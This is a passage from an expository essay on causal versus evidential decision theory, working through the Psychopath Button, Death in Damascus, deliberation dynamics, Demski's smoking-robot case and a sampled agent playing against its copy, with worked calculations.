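Whatever one makes of the objection, Paul's figure of 0.01 already contains a prediction about himself. Suppose he thinks he is a psychopath with probability 0.9 if he presses and 0.005 if he refrains. Then p can only be 0.01 if his credence that he will press is about 0.0056. With these conditional probabilities fixed, his self-prediction determines the value of pressing:

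| Credence that he will press | Probability that he is a psychopath | U(press) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 1.0% | 8.9 |
| 5% | 5.0% | 4.5 |
| 9.6% | 9.1% | 0 |
| 20% | 18.4% | −10.2 |
| 90% | 81.1% | −79.2 |

So CDT favours pressing at the start only because Paul is more than 99% sure that he won't press.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced an even less stable problem to decision theory in 1978. Death's appointment book lists where he will meet each person, and he predicts people's movements very reliably. A woman in Damascus learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and she dies if she and Death are in the same city.

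In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Saira Khan analyses a version in which the woman, called Tereza, values survival at 10 and loses 1 by fleeing.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

Let a be Tereza's probability that Death will be in Aleppo.

U(stay) = 10a

U(flee) = 9(1 − a) − a = 9 − 10a

Fleeing and staying are each worth 4.5 when a = 0.45. Fleeing is better when a is lower, and staying is better when a is higher.

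Suppose Death is right 99% of the time, whichever city Tereza chooses. If she is sure she will stay, a is 0.01, so staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing is worth 8.9. If she is sure she will flee, a is 0.99, so staying is worth 9.9 and fleeing is worth −0.9. Each act looks worse than the other when she is sure she will do it. Under EDT, the values don't depend on which act she expects to do. V(stay) is 0.1 and V(flee) is −0.9, so she stays and avoids the journey.

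If Tereza follows causal decision theory, she is indifferent at only one value of f, her credence that she will flee. Since a = 0.99f + 0.01(1 − f) = 0.01 + 0.98f, and she is indifferent when a = 0.45, that value is 0.44/0.98, or about 0.449. With a perfect predictor, it would be exactly 0.45. Khan gives 0.474, which doesn't follow from the payoffs in her table. It is close to 9/19, the answer if fleeing into Death were worth 0 instead of −1. Her argument works with either 0.449 or 0.474.

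### Choosing for the person one will be

Richard Jeffrey tried to deal with self-prediction by changing the rule for choosing. He advised agents to make ratifiable decisions, or, as he put it, "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." Sobel quotes his definition from the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. An option is ratifiable if, on the hypothesis that the agent will finally choose it, no other option is more desirable. Let A* be the decision to do A, and let V(B | A*) be the value of doing B, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have if it knew it had decided on A. Then A is ratifiable if V(A | A*) is at least as high as V(B | A*) for every alternative B.

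The definition separates deciding from acting, which lets an evidential agent reach causal answers without using causal concepts. In the twin prisoner's dilemma with the prison terms given earlier, suppose that once a prisoner knows his decision, his act gives him no further evidence about his twin. If he has decided to confess, his twin has almost certainly confessed too. Confession is then ratifiable, because it gets him −4 and silence would get him −10. If he has decided to stay silent, his twin is almost certainly silent too. Silence is not ratifiable, because it gets him −1 and confessing would get him 0. The rule therefore recommends confessing, as CDT does.

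Van Fraassen's case of correlated slips is a counterexample to the ratifiability rule. In that case, the act is still evidence about the twin after the decision, so silence is the only ratifiable choice. By the time the 1983 edition appeared, Jeffrey no longer considered ratifiability a complete solution. Sobel thinks his own Popcorn Problem is a more natural counterexample. If the man supposes that he has decided to go, he is nearly certain that there is popcorn, so going is ratifiable. If he supposes that he has decided to stay, then finding himself on the way to the lobby would suggest that the flashed word had overridden his decision. Going would still be a sign of popcorn, so staying, which Sobel considers the rational choice, is not ratifiable.

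CDT can use the same idea. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, defines an act as causally ratifiable if it has the highest U on the supposition that the agent has irrevocably chosen it. Neither of Tereza's acts passes. Neither do Paul's: once he has settled on pressing, pressing is worth −89, and once he has settled on refraining, pressing is worth about 9.5. A rule against choosing anything one will regret would leave both of them with no permissible act. A weaker rule, which forbids a regrettable act only when some other act would not be regretted, would rule nothing out for either of them. (Randomising between the two acts looks like a way out, but Joyce doubts that it is.)

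### Deliberation as a feedback loop

In the 1980s the philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which an agent learns from its own changing inclinations. The loop runs as follows:

1. The agent has a credence for each act, and works out the probabilities of the states from them.
2. It calculates the expected utility of each act.
3. It becomes more confident that it will do whichever act looks better, because it expects to choose by expected utility.
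4. The new act credences change the probabilities of the states, so the agent returns to the second step. It stops when nothing changes any more.

Joyce gives one rule for the third step. The agent multiplies its credence in each act by that act's utility and divides by the average utility of all the acts, weighted by its current credences. The rule needs positive utilities, so the calculation below adds 2 to all of Tereza's payoffs before applying it. (The table shows the original values.) She starts out 20% confident that she will flee:

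| Round | Credence in fleeing | Probability of Death in Aleppo | U(stay) | U(flee) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.206 | 2.06 | 6.94 |
| 1 | 0.355 | 0.358 | 3.58 | 5.42 |
| 2 | 0.423 | 0.424 | 4.24 | 4.76 |
| 3 | 0.442 | 0.443 | 4.43 | 4.57 |
| Limit | 0.449 | 0.450 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

If Tereza had started out 95% confident that she would flee, she would have reached the same prediction, 0.449. At that point she has no reason to revise it in either direction, so her deliberation removes the instability, although it doesn't select an act.

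### Waiting for equilibrium

Egan's objection assumes that a causal agent must act on the utilities it first calculates. Joyce thinks this misrepresents causal decision theory. In his view, an agent should evaluate its acts using its current beliefs, but should act on that evaluation only if two conditions hold. First, its beliefs must take account of all the available evidence about what its acts would cause, including evidence about what it is likely to do. Second, the evaluation must be compatible with the agent being confident that it will do whatever maximises expected utility.

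Paul's initial evaluation fails on both counts. He has not yet taken into account that he prefers pressing, which is evidence that he will press and therefore that he is a psychopath. He also can't be confident that he will do the best act, because pressing is best only while he thinks he is unlikely to do it. If he keeps deliberating, he settles at a 9.6% credence in pressing and a 1/11 probability that he is a psychopath. At that point the two acts tie, and he may do either.

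Frank Arntzenius defended a similar view in 2008. He connected avoiding foreseeable regret with the principle that, if only new evidence will change an agent's desires, its desires now should equal the average of those it expects to have later. On Khan's account, both philosophers recommend that Tereza flee with the equilibrium probability. Joyce's 2009 version is more permissive, since it accepts any act to which the agent still gives some credence at equilibrium. The agent picks one without judging it better than the other.

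This won't satisfy people who share Egan's intuition, because Joyce's Paul may still press the button. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes Joyce's proposal as an extension of CDT to unstable cases and argues that FDT does better. An FDT agent in Tereza's position treats Death's forecast as depending on its decision procedure. It therefore values staying at 0.1 and fleeing at −0.9, so it stays without having to deliberate towards an equilibrium.

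### The cost of stopping early or predicting badly

A causal agent that stops deliberating too soon acts on a valuation that its own choice will reverse. If Tereza stops at round 0, she flees because fleeing seems worth 6.94, but once she knows she is fleeing, she values it at −0.9. Similarly, Paul's valuation of pressing falls from 8.9 to −89 once he knows he is pressing.

Longer deliberation doesn't necessarily lead to better results. Suppose Death is right 99% of the time about people who reason as Tereza does. Those who stay then average 0.1 and those who flee average −0.9, however long they deliberated. A group that flees at the equilibrium rate of 44.9% averages about −0.35, which is better than stopping at round 0 and fleeing, but worse than always staying and far below the 4.5 that each member calculated at equilibrium. A defender of CDT would answer that U measures what an act can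 be expected to bring about, given where Death is likely to be, and doesn't forecast how people who choose it will fare. That may be right, but it means that reaching equilibrium gives an agent a stable evaluation without guaranteeing a better outcome.

Huttegger also cites later work by Armendt in which a rational causal agent may stop deliberating when the resources it uses or other constraints force it to. Huttegger treats the ideal in which deliberation uses no resources as a limiting case of Armendt's account.

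An agent can reach the wrong conclusion if it misreads its own inclinations while deliberating. Suppose Paul always estimates his chance of pressing at half its true value. He stops deliberating when his estimate reaches 9.6%, so the true chance is 19.2%. If he had used the true figure, his probability of being a psychopath would have been about 17.7%, and he would have valued pressing at −9.5. Instead he values the two acts equally and thinks either is fine. Further deliberation won't correct this, because each round uses the same distorted estimate.

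Even an accurate reading of one's inclinations leaves open what to infer from them. Joyce shows this with Murder Lesion, another of Egan's cases. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. Success is worth 10, a miss is worth −10 and refraining is worth 0. A brain lesion makes people miss, but it also gives many of them the nerve to shoot. 30% of people have the lesion. Of those, 70% shoot, compared with 10% of people without it. The agent is indifferent when it thinks it is 50% likely to have the lesion. Joyce works out two ways to get there:

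| | What the agent holds fixed | Equilibrium credence in shooting |
|---|---|---|
| Free updating | The chance of having the lesion, given each act | 60% |
| Constrained updating | The chance of shooting, given the lesion or its absence | 40% |

The free updater concludes from its inclination that it is more likely to shoot than other people are, whether or not it has the lesion. The constrained updater assumes that it is like everyone else, so a strong inclination to shoot can only mean that it probably has the lesion. Two causal agents with the same starting beliefs and utilities can therefore make self-predictions that are 20 percentage points apart. Joyce leans towards constrained updating in this case but says he has no principled argument against free updating. The calculations for Paul and Tereza use free updating.

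### Can deliberation reconcile the theories?

Skyrms also used his loop to test the tickle defence. Eells assumed that the agent knows its own beliefs and desires, and Jeffrey held that it has this knowledge at the end of deliberation, but neither explained in detail how the agent gets it. Skyrms asked whether an evidential agent that starts without this knowledge would acquire it by deliberating, and so take both boxes.

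In Newcomb's problem the answer turns on one quantity. Let the gap be the amount by which taking one box raises the probability that the million is there:

gap = P(million | one box) − P(million | both boxes)

V(one box) − V(both boxes) = 1,000,000 × gap − 1,000

EDT therefore favours one box when the gap is above 0.001 and both boxes when it is below. If deliberation did not change the gap, as would happen if the agent learned only which act it was leaning towards, an evidential agent would become steadily more confident that it would take one box.

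Skyrms represented Eells's idea by making the gap depend on the agent's act credence. The gap is large while the agent is undecided and shrinks smoothly to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act. In an invented example, the gap is 3.2x(1 − x), where x is the agent's credence that it will take both boxes. At x = 0.5 the gap is 0.8, so taking one box looks much better, and x falls until it reaches about 0.0003, where the gap is 0.001 and the acts tie. If x drops any lower, taking both boxes looks better and x rises again. The agent therefore stays near that point, nearly sure of taking one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

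With these numbers, the agent becomes certain that it will take both boxes only if it starts more than 99.97% sure of it. From other starting points it reaches the tie, where EDT permits either act. CDT never permits taking one box, so the theories still differ.

Eells responded by adding an agent's sense of urgency to the model, so that an agent in a hurry avoids getting stuck. Huttegger objects that urgency is not among the beliefs and preferences that EDT uses, and that Eells had therefore in effect proposed a new theory. Huttegger also thinks it is unclear whether urgency would push the agent towards taking both boxes.

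His own solution drops Skyrms's assumption that the gap closes as the agent becomes certain of an act. An agent might finish learning about its motives while still undecided, so he lets the gap shrink through a separate process that continues throughout deliberation. The two conditional probabilities move towards each other regardless of how the act credences change, and they stay equal once they meet.

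Suppose the gap starts at 0.8 and halves in each round. For the first nine rounds, taking one box still looks better, and the agent grows more confident that it will do so. After the tenth halving, the gap is about 0.0008, so taking both boxes looks better, and the agent becomes more confident of taking both until it is certain. Huttegger shows that this happens from almost every starting point and for a wide class of rules, provided that the agent keeps moving towards the act that looks better and the gap keeps closing.

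The reversal also explains why Skyrms's agent got stuck. It stopped as soon as the two acts were equally attractive, although its act was still evidence about the million. Huttegger thinks a sophisticated agent would keep deliberating, since there was more to learn. In his model, a small further reduction in the gap breaks the tie and sends the agent towards taking both boxes.

This improves on Skyrms's result, but it relies on the gap becoming small enough. Huttegger points out that the gap needn't disappear entirely, but with the usual prizes it has to fall below 0.001. If deliberation removed 99% of an initial gap of 0.8, the remaining 0.008 would still make EDT favour one box. A larger sum in the transparent box raises the threshold, so with $100,000 in it the gap would only have to fall below 0.1. An agent forced to choose during the first nine rounds would also take one box.

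Huttegger accepts that the gap doesn't always close. Deliberation may cycle without producing information, or the agent may believe that the predictor knows more than it does about how it makes decisions. In the second case, the agent thinks that something besides its beliefs, its desires and the decision rule it endorses influences its choice. Huttegger describes such an agent as lacking integrity. Because it doesn't expect to be fully effective as an agent, he allows that EDT and CDT can still conflict for it.

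He considers this an uncomfortable position for followers of either theory. The causal agent takes both boxes regardless, but it too believes that hidden factors help determine its choice, so it "may choose correctly for the wrong reasons". Still, the exception is large, because an agent doesn't have to be confused or irrational to think that someone else can predict it better than it can predict itself. Huttegger agrees that this belief is not obviously irrational.

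### Why Death in Damascus resists

Khan applies Huttegger's model to Tereza and finds that closing the gap doesn't settle what she should do. Let s be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and t the probability that he is there given that she flees.

V(stay) = 10s

V(flee) = 9(1 − t) − t = 9 − 10t

These are equal when s + t = 0.9. Khan pictures the agent's state of mind as a point in a cube whose three dimensions are s, t and the act credence. She calls the points where s + t = 0.9 the plane of indifference. An evidential Tereza moves towards staying when she is above this plane and towards fleeing when she is below it.

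As Tereza deliberates, s and t approach each other. Khan thinks the most plausible way for this to happen is by equal steps, because both numbers reflect Death's reliability and neither deserves more trust than the other. But if s rises by as much as t falls, their sum never changes, so she can't cross the plane and her choice is fixed before she starts deliberating. Suppose she begins with s = 0.01 and t = 0.99. Both end at 0.5, where staying is worth 5 and fleeing is worth 4, so she stays. If she had begun with s = 0.01 and t = 0.79, both would have ended at 0.4 and she would have fled.

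Newcomb's problem is different because its plane of indifference depends on the difference between the two conditional probabilities, and lies where that difference is 0.001. As the difference shrinks to zero, an agent that began on the one-box side must cross the plane, so the agent always finishes on the side that favours taking both boxes, regardless of speed or route. Khan proves that this contrast holds for all problems with two acts and two states whose payoffs have the same structure as one of these two cases.

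An evidential Tereza would end up like Joyce's causal agent only if she reached independence with s and t both exactly 0.45 and a credence in fleeing of exactly 0.449. Unless she started on the plane with that credence, the steps would have to be unequal and the two processes would have to run at just the right relative speeds. Khan reasonably describes such a reconciliation as forced.

The conclusion depends on what Tereza infers from her growing certainty. In the first example above, she is sure that she will stay, yet gives even odds that a highly reliable Death will be waiting for her there. Huttegger regards a similar result in Newcomb's problem as an artefact of a simplified model, and he allows an agent that is certain of taking both boxes to become certain that the million is missing. If Tereza reasoned this way, being certain of staying would convince her that Death was in Damascus,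 and fleeing would then look better. EDT would be closer to CDT, but only because her decision would now be unstable in the same way as a causal agent's.

### Can a deliberating agent predict itself at all?

All of these models assign probabilities to acts that the agent is still deciding between. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision model should contain no such probabilities, and Isaac Levi defended a similar view for decades. Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek have argued against Spohn and Levi.

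One argument for Spohn and Levi's side is that betting odds, which philosophers often use to measure credences, don't reliably measure a person's credence about his own choice. Suppose a man would pay $1 to have coffee instead of tea. Someone offers him a ticket that pays $5 if he drinks tea. He should buy it at any price below $4 and then drink tea. On the usual reading of bets, his credence that he will drink tea is 80%, yet without the ticket he would certainly have had coffee. The price he will accept reflects how much he prefers coffee, not what he expected to drink.

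Defenders of act credences can accept the arithmetic. The ticket gave the man a new reason to drink tea, so it changed the credence it was supposed to measure. This makes betting a bad way to measure act credences, but it doesn't show that no such credences exist. Someone who has ordered coffee every day for ten years can surely expect to order it tomorrow, even though the choice will be up to him.

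Levi also argued that self-prediction conflicts with regarding one's options as open. If an agent is certain that it will choose rationally and knows which act is best, it must give every other act a probability of zero. It then can't regard those acts as open, so it has nothing left to deliberate about. This problem is serious for an agent that has finished its calculations, but less so for one that is still working them out, as in Skyrms's loop, because that agent doesn't yet know which act is best.

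Joyce argues that during deliberation, act credences are ordinary predictions based on the agent's current motives. At equilibrium, when deliberation ends, they reflect how strongly the agent is drawn to each act after considering everything relevant, and are no longer simply predictions. Tereza's 0.449 would then describe the balance of her motives, and both options would remain open to her.

The remaining objection is that act credences are useless, because an agent can choose by comparing utilities without estimating what it will choose. This is true for a causal agent in Newcomb's problem, but it can't fully hold in Death in Damascus, where Tereza needs a probability that Death will be in Aleppo before she can apply CDT. If that probability is *a*, and she knows that Death is right 99% of the time about either choice, the laws of probability fix her credence in fleeing at (*a* − 0.01)/0.98.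 She can avoid having an act credence only by having no definite probability for where Death will be, and then CDT can't tell her whether to stay or flee.

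## Agents that cannot see what drives their choices

Tereza and Paul could discover their inclinations by deliberating, but some influences stay hidden however long an agent deliberates. One argument for CDT is that it protects agents from mistakes about these hidden influences. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, examines this argument in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (a steelman is the strongest version of an argument). According to the argument, CDT and EDT would agree for an ideal agent that could condition on everything that feeds into its decision. Real agents can't observe all of those inputs, so EDT goes wrong, and CDT corrects this error by cutting the links that the missing observations would have screened off.

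The first half of the argument extends Eells's reasoning from motives to every influence on the act. A variable is a parent of the act if it influences the act directly. If the agent knows all the parents, they screen off its act from every state that the act doesn't affect, and V equals U. The two theories can therefore disagree only when some parent is hidden from the agent. It is less clear that cutting the link is the right repair when they do disagree.

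Demski thinks the ordinary smoking lesion problem can't settle this, because EDT agents who know the statistics would all abstain from smoking, which removes the correlation. He needed a case in which EDT agents' own behaviour preserves the correlation.

### Robots that do not know what they like

Demski imagines robots with two parts. A world-model holds the robot's probabilities, and a decision module combines those probabilities with the robot's utility function to score each act. The world-model has no direct access to the utility function or to the workings of the decision module. The robot therefore acts on its preferences without knowing them, and it can learn about them only from what it does. Demski admits that this is a bad design, but he doesn't consider it unrealistic as an extrapolation of the AI systems of 2017, or as a picture of people's ignorance of their own values.

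Half the robots are smoke-lovers, who value smoking at 10. The others value it at −1, because tobacco costs money. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether or not the robot smokes. Every robot values being destroyed at −100 and knows all of this except its own type.

| | Hunted, smokes | Hunted, abstains | Not hunted, smokes | Not hunted, abstains |
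|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover's utility | −90 | −100 | 10 | 0 |
| Other robot's utility | −101 | −100 | −1 | 0 |

A smoke-lover is never in the last two columns, but it has to consider them because it doesn't know that it is a smoke-lover.

A causal smoke-lover smokes, since smoking is worth 10 more to it whether or not it is on the list. To find what an evidential smoke-lover does, suppose every robot has an exploration rate ε, a small fixed probability of acting at random, so that some robots of each type always smoke. Robots that dislike smoking smoke only at that rate. Let smoke-lovers smoke k times as often. Since the two types are equally common,

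P(smoke-lover | smokes) = kε / (kε + ε) = k / (k + 1)

Nearly all robots of both types abstain, so P(smoke-lover | abstains) stays close to 0.5. For a smoke-lover,

V(smoke) = 10 − 100k / (k + 1)

V(abstain) = −50

If smoke-lovers smoked only at the exploration rate, k would be 1 and smoking would be worth −40, so they would smoke more. If they smoked nearly all the time, smoking would be an almost certain sign of being on the list. It would be worth about −90, while abstaining would be worth about 0, so they would smoke less. The population settles where the two acts tie. That requires k / (k + 1) = 0.6, so k = 1.5. (Small random errors in each robot's calculation are enough to produce the mixture.)

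With an exploration rate of 1%, evidential smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5% of the time. In the other 98.5% of cases, they give up 10 units for nothing, like the abstainers in the earlier smoking example, because the hunter kills them anyway.

The result depends on how common smoke-lovers are. If n is their share of the population and ε is very small, then

k = 1 + 1 / (9n − 10n²), for n below 0.9

When n is above 0.9, smoke-lovers smoke with probability 10 − 9/n, which no longer depends on the exploration rate. A commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* worked out both cases and confirmed them with a short simulation.

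| Share of smoke-lovers | How often evidential smoke-lovers smoke |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.25 times the exploration rate |
| 50% | 1.5 times the exploration rate |
| 80% | 2.25 times the exploration rate |
| 95% | 53% of the time |
| 99% | 91% of the time |
| 100% | always |

The table also applies to robots with some evidence about their own type, if n is the share of smoke-lovers among robots with the same evidence. A robot that is 80% sure it loves smoking still behaves almost as if it knew nothing about its type, and one that is 95% sure smokes about half the time.

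Choosing a policy in advance doesn't help. An "updateless" agent, in Demski's sense, asks its decision theory for a policy as soon as it comes into existence. But these robots don't know their type to begin with, so they have no earlier, more ignorant position from which to choose. Another reader suggested that the robots could all rewrite themselves to follow CDT, with access to their true utility function. But a robot that dislikes smoking doesn't know that it does, so it expects that its rewritten self might smoke and has a reason to refuse. Willingness to be rewritten would then be a sign of loving smoke, and the original problem would return.

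### A case that goes the other way

In a comment on *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Johannes Treutlein kept the robots and the hunter but changed the payoffs so that CDT does badly. The robots no longer care about dying. A smoke-lover gets 10 units of pleasure from smoking, followed by an illness worth −100 unless the hunter kills the robot first. Smoking is therefore worth 10 to a smoke-lover that is on the list and −90 to one that isn't. For the other robots, smoking is worth −100 in either case, and abstaining is worth 0 to every robot.

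Every smoke-lover is on the list, so every smoke-lover would gain 10 by smoking. A causal smoke-lover doesn't know its type and gives each possibility a probability of one half:

U(smoke) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

It abstains. An evidential smoke-lover reasons that a robot of the other type would never have a reason to smoke, so a robot that smokes is almost certainly a smoke-lover:

V(smoke) ≈ 1 × 10 + 0 × (−90) = 10

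It smokes, and gets the 10. CDT has cut a link that carried useful information.

Treutlein thinks the trouble in both cases is that the robots combine two states of knowledge in one expected-utility calculation. A smoke-lover's probabilities come from a world-model that lacks information about the robot's type, while its utilities come from a module that in effect has that information. The robot therefore uses a smoke-lover's utilities even to score the possibility that it isn't a smoke-lover. A consistent robot would score each possibility with the utility function it would have if that possibility were true. Both types would then get the same totals and make the same choice, so the choice would not be evidence of the robot's type, and EDT and CDT would agree.

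Consistency has a price, though. In Demski's original case the consistent sums are

smoke: 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5

abstain: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

All the robots smoke, including the half that dislike it. In the reversed case, smoking has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, so all the robots abstain, and those that like smoking lose the 10 units they would have gained from it. The disagreement disappears only because the robots have stopped acting on their actual preferences.

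One reader defended CDT's answer in the reversed case by retelling it with a magic sword. The sword helps a good person do heroic things, which a good person values at 10, and makes an evil person itch for life. People in the story don't know whether they are good or evil. The reader argued that if most of them are evil, someone who is actually good should still leave the sword alone, because on the available information he is probably evil. A person who can introspect might notice a warm feeling at the thought of wielding the sword and infer that he is good, but the problem doesn't supply that extra information.

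The strength of this reply depends on what other people do. In the reversed case, a population of EDT agents that sometimes act at random can settle into either of two stable patterns. If smoke-lovers usually smoke, smoking is strong evidence of being a smoke-lover, and smoking is safe. If everyone abstains except at random, a smoker is equally likely to be either type. Smoking is then worth −40 under EDT too, so everyone goes on abstaining. Smoking becomes worthwhile only when it makes the robot more than 90% sure that it is a smoke-lover, so smoke-lovers must already smoke more than nine times as often as the others. Treutlein's calculation describes a robot in the first population, and the sword story describes someone in the second.

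The same loss of information can occur without a hunter. Suppose a football fan can never remember which team he supports, but almost always grabs his own team's merchandise on impulse. He is choosing among mugs for four teams, and values the right mug at 10 and a wrong one at −10. If 90% of the mugs he buys turn out to be the right ones, buying one is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 under EDT. Under CDT, each mug keeps its starting probability of one in four, because his support for a team is a hidden cause of the choice. Buying one is then worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5, so he doesn't buy one. The problem is more serious for a damaged computer. If a program finds itself about to do something bizarre, that is evidence that a fault has altered its reasoning. Under CDT, this evidence doesn't affect the value of the act, because the fault is a cause of the act and not an effect.

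So EDT can treat evidence as if it were influence, and CDT can throw away evidence because it isn't influence. A natural compromise is to pick an act that is causally best once the agent has counted its choosing that act as evidence. This is Joyce's causal ratifiability. In Demski's original case, smoking is the only choice that passes this test for a smoke-lover. In the reversed case, where smoke-lovers may follow either pattern, smoking passes where smoking is a sign of loving it, but abstaining passes too. For the fan, every mug passes, and so does leaving without one. The test allows the best act in each case, but it doesn't always select it. (Demski's reply to Treutlein was a different rule, which scores an act by its "gain" over the alternative.)

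### How often would the cause stay hidden?

Finding a natural example of an agent in the robots' position is harder than it looks. In the discussion of *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, one reader proposed an agent deciding whether to attempt a mission. Success is worth 100, failure is worth −1,000, and the agent thinks the chance of success is 50%. It can first run a calculation that reduces its payoff by 10 and moves its estimate to either 1% or 99%. A causal agent runs the calculation, because doing so has an expected value of 34.5, while attempting the mission without it has an expected value of −450. The reader thought that an evidential agent would sometimes attempt the mission without running the calculation. If it saw itself making the attempt, it would infer that it must have got the 99% answer, and it would value the attempt at 89.

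Demski answered that EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, and this agent knows that it hasn't run the calculation. Attempts made in that state fail half the time, so they are worth −450 under EDT as well. The reader accepted that the example had confused the act with the computation behind it. The theories give different results only if the agent lacks information about something that has already shaped its choice, so an unfinished calculation isn't enough.

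Demski later became more doubtful that such cases should count against a decision theory. In *coherent care*, he calls a decision problem calibrated for a decision procedure if the probabilities the problem gives the agent match what happens when the agent uses that procedure. The ordinary smoking lesion isn't calibrated for CDT. Someone who knows he follows CDT expects to smoke whatever his genes are, so he can't believe the smoking statistics apply to him. Demski thinks it is unfair to give an agent a false description of its situation and then blame it for choosing badly.

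That puts Demski at odds with Lewis, who wanted decision theory to advise people who know themselves imperfectly. Demski replies that, from a designer's point of view, nobody builds a flaw into an agent on purpose, and that even an agent with no introspective access to its beliefs, preferences or decision procedure should learn how it behaves over time. According to *coherent care*, this knowledge is enough for the tickle defence.

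This criticism applies only partly to the smoking robots, because their population figures are correct and come from their own behaviour. However, they have no record of their own past choices. An evidential smoke-lover would learn very little from such a record if it covered only decisions like this one. At a 1% exploration rate, it would have to tell whether it smokes 1.5% or 1% of the time. If those rates held steady, it would typically need about 2,000 choices before the odds that it was a smoke-lover reached nine to one. It would learn much faster from choices in which smoking is not bad news, such as those it made before it had heard of the hunter.

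Demski's reply is also more convincing for designers than for everyone else. A designer can give an agent a record of its behaviour, but someone predicting what an existing system will do must work with whatever self-knowledge the system has.

### Knowing how often without knowing why

Eells's version of the tickle defence requires an agent to know its beliefs and desires. An agent that chooses at random with fixed probabilities can get the same result by knowing only those probabilities. Game theorists call such a set of probabilities a mixed strategy. Write D for the mixed strategy that the agent settles on, and A for the act that it then draws:

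hidden causes → D → A

The result rests on four assumptions:

1. Every act has at least a small probability, so that P(S | A) is always defined.
2. The agent gives an act more than this minimum only if the act has the highest expected utility by its own theory.
3. When the agent compares its acts, it already knows which mixed strategy it will settle on. This is mixed-strategy ratifiability.
4. Nothing except D affects which act the agent draws.

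The proof is short. By the fourth assumption, hidden causes can influence the act only through D. By the third, the agent knows D. D therefore screens off the act from every state that the act doesn't affect:

P(S | A & D) = P(S | D)

V and U are then equal for every act. The first two assumptions limit both kinds of agent in the same way, so evidential and causal agents have exactly the same strategies open to them. The agent needs to know how likely it is to choose each act, but not what causes the choice.

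In the smoking robots example, suppose an evidential smoke-lover knows that its strategy is to smoke nearly always. Only smoke-lovers would adopt that strategy, so it knows that the hunter will kill it. It compares −90 for smoking with −100 for abstaining and smokes, as it expected to. Now suppose that every smoke-lover's strategy is to smoke only at the exploration rate, and that this one knows it. The strategy no longer distinguishes the two types, so the robot compares −40 for smoking with −50 for abstaining. It prefers to smoke, which contradicts the assumption that it would smoke only at the exploration rate. Smoking nearly always is therefore the only consistent strategy, and CDT also recommends it.

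The fourth assumption is the easiest to break. A predictor that can foresee the outcome of the agent's random draw, not just its probabilities, has information that D doesn't screen off. In Newcomb's problem with such a predictor, EDT still favours taking one box and CDT still favours taking both. Van Fraassen's correlated slips also break the assumption, since something other than the prisoner's choice affects what he does.

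Under the second assumption, the agent compares acts, although it is choosing a mixed strategy. If it compared strategies directly, settling on one would be evidence about the hidden causes, and the theories could disagree again. But an agent that is certain which strategy it will adopt gives the others a probability of zero, so it can't work out what they would indicate and can't use EDT to compare them with its own. The proof doesn't settle whether to give up the agent's certainty or the EDT comparison, which is a choice about how to define the theories.

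Real agents won't know their strategies exactly. If an agent considers possible only strategies very close to its true one, its act carries very little evidence, so V and U differ only slightly. This approximate result holds only if the agent responds smoothly to small changes in its beliefs. An agent that switches sharply from one act to another when the second act's value overtakes the first's may have no strategy that it could know and still follow.

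Some correlations don't fit the diagram. In the XOR blackmail puzzle, an honest and accurate predictor writes to a homeowner demanding money. The predictor explains that it sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the homeowner will pay. Once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so EDT recommends paying. The termites and the payment have no common cause. They are correlated because the homeowner has received a letter whose arrival depended on both. Learning one's own strategy removes evidence that passes through the causes of an act, but this evidence does not pass through them.

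### A sampled agent and its copy

The result applies most directly to a program that computes a probability for each action and then samples one. Suppose such a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, and the two make their draws independently. The program's own payoffs are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

Let c be the probability that the copy cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and d the probability that the copy cooperates given that the agent defects.

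V(cooperate) = c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1

V(defect) = 2d

EDT therefore favours cooperation only when c − d is greater than 0.5. CDT uses one probability for both acts, so defecting is always better by 1.

If the draws are independent, the agent's act is evidence about the copy only because it is evidence about the cooperation rate they share. When the agent knows that rate exactly, c equals d and EDT recommends defecting, even if the rate is 99%.

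Now suppose that the agent doesn't know the rate. A standard way to represent this is a Beta(a, a) distribution, which is symmetrical around 50%. When a is large, the agent is nearly sure that the rate is close to 50%. When a is 1, every rate is equally likely. When a is below 1, most of the probability lies near 0% and 100%, as it would for an agent that expects to be consistent but doesn't know which act it consistently chooses. With this distribution,

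c = (a + 1) / (2a + 1)

d = a / (2a + 1)

c − d = 1 / (2a + 1)

The gap is above 0.5 only if a is below 0.5.

| What the agent believes about the rate | c | d | V(cooperate) | V(defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably near 0% or 100% (a = 0.1) | 0.917 | 0.083 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| a = 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All rates equally likely (a = 1) | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Probably near 50% (a = 10) | 0.524 | 0.476 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
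| Exactly 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 1 |

Ignorance alone is therefore not enough to make an evidential agent cooperate. An agent that considers every rate equally likely still defects. To cooperate, an agent has to expect the rate to be close to 0 or 1, because only then does a single act reveal much about it. If m is the average rate the agent expects, the gap is the variance of its distribution divided by m(1 − m), where m(1 − m) is the largest variance possible with that average. EDT favours cooperation only when the variance is more than half of that maximum.

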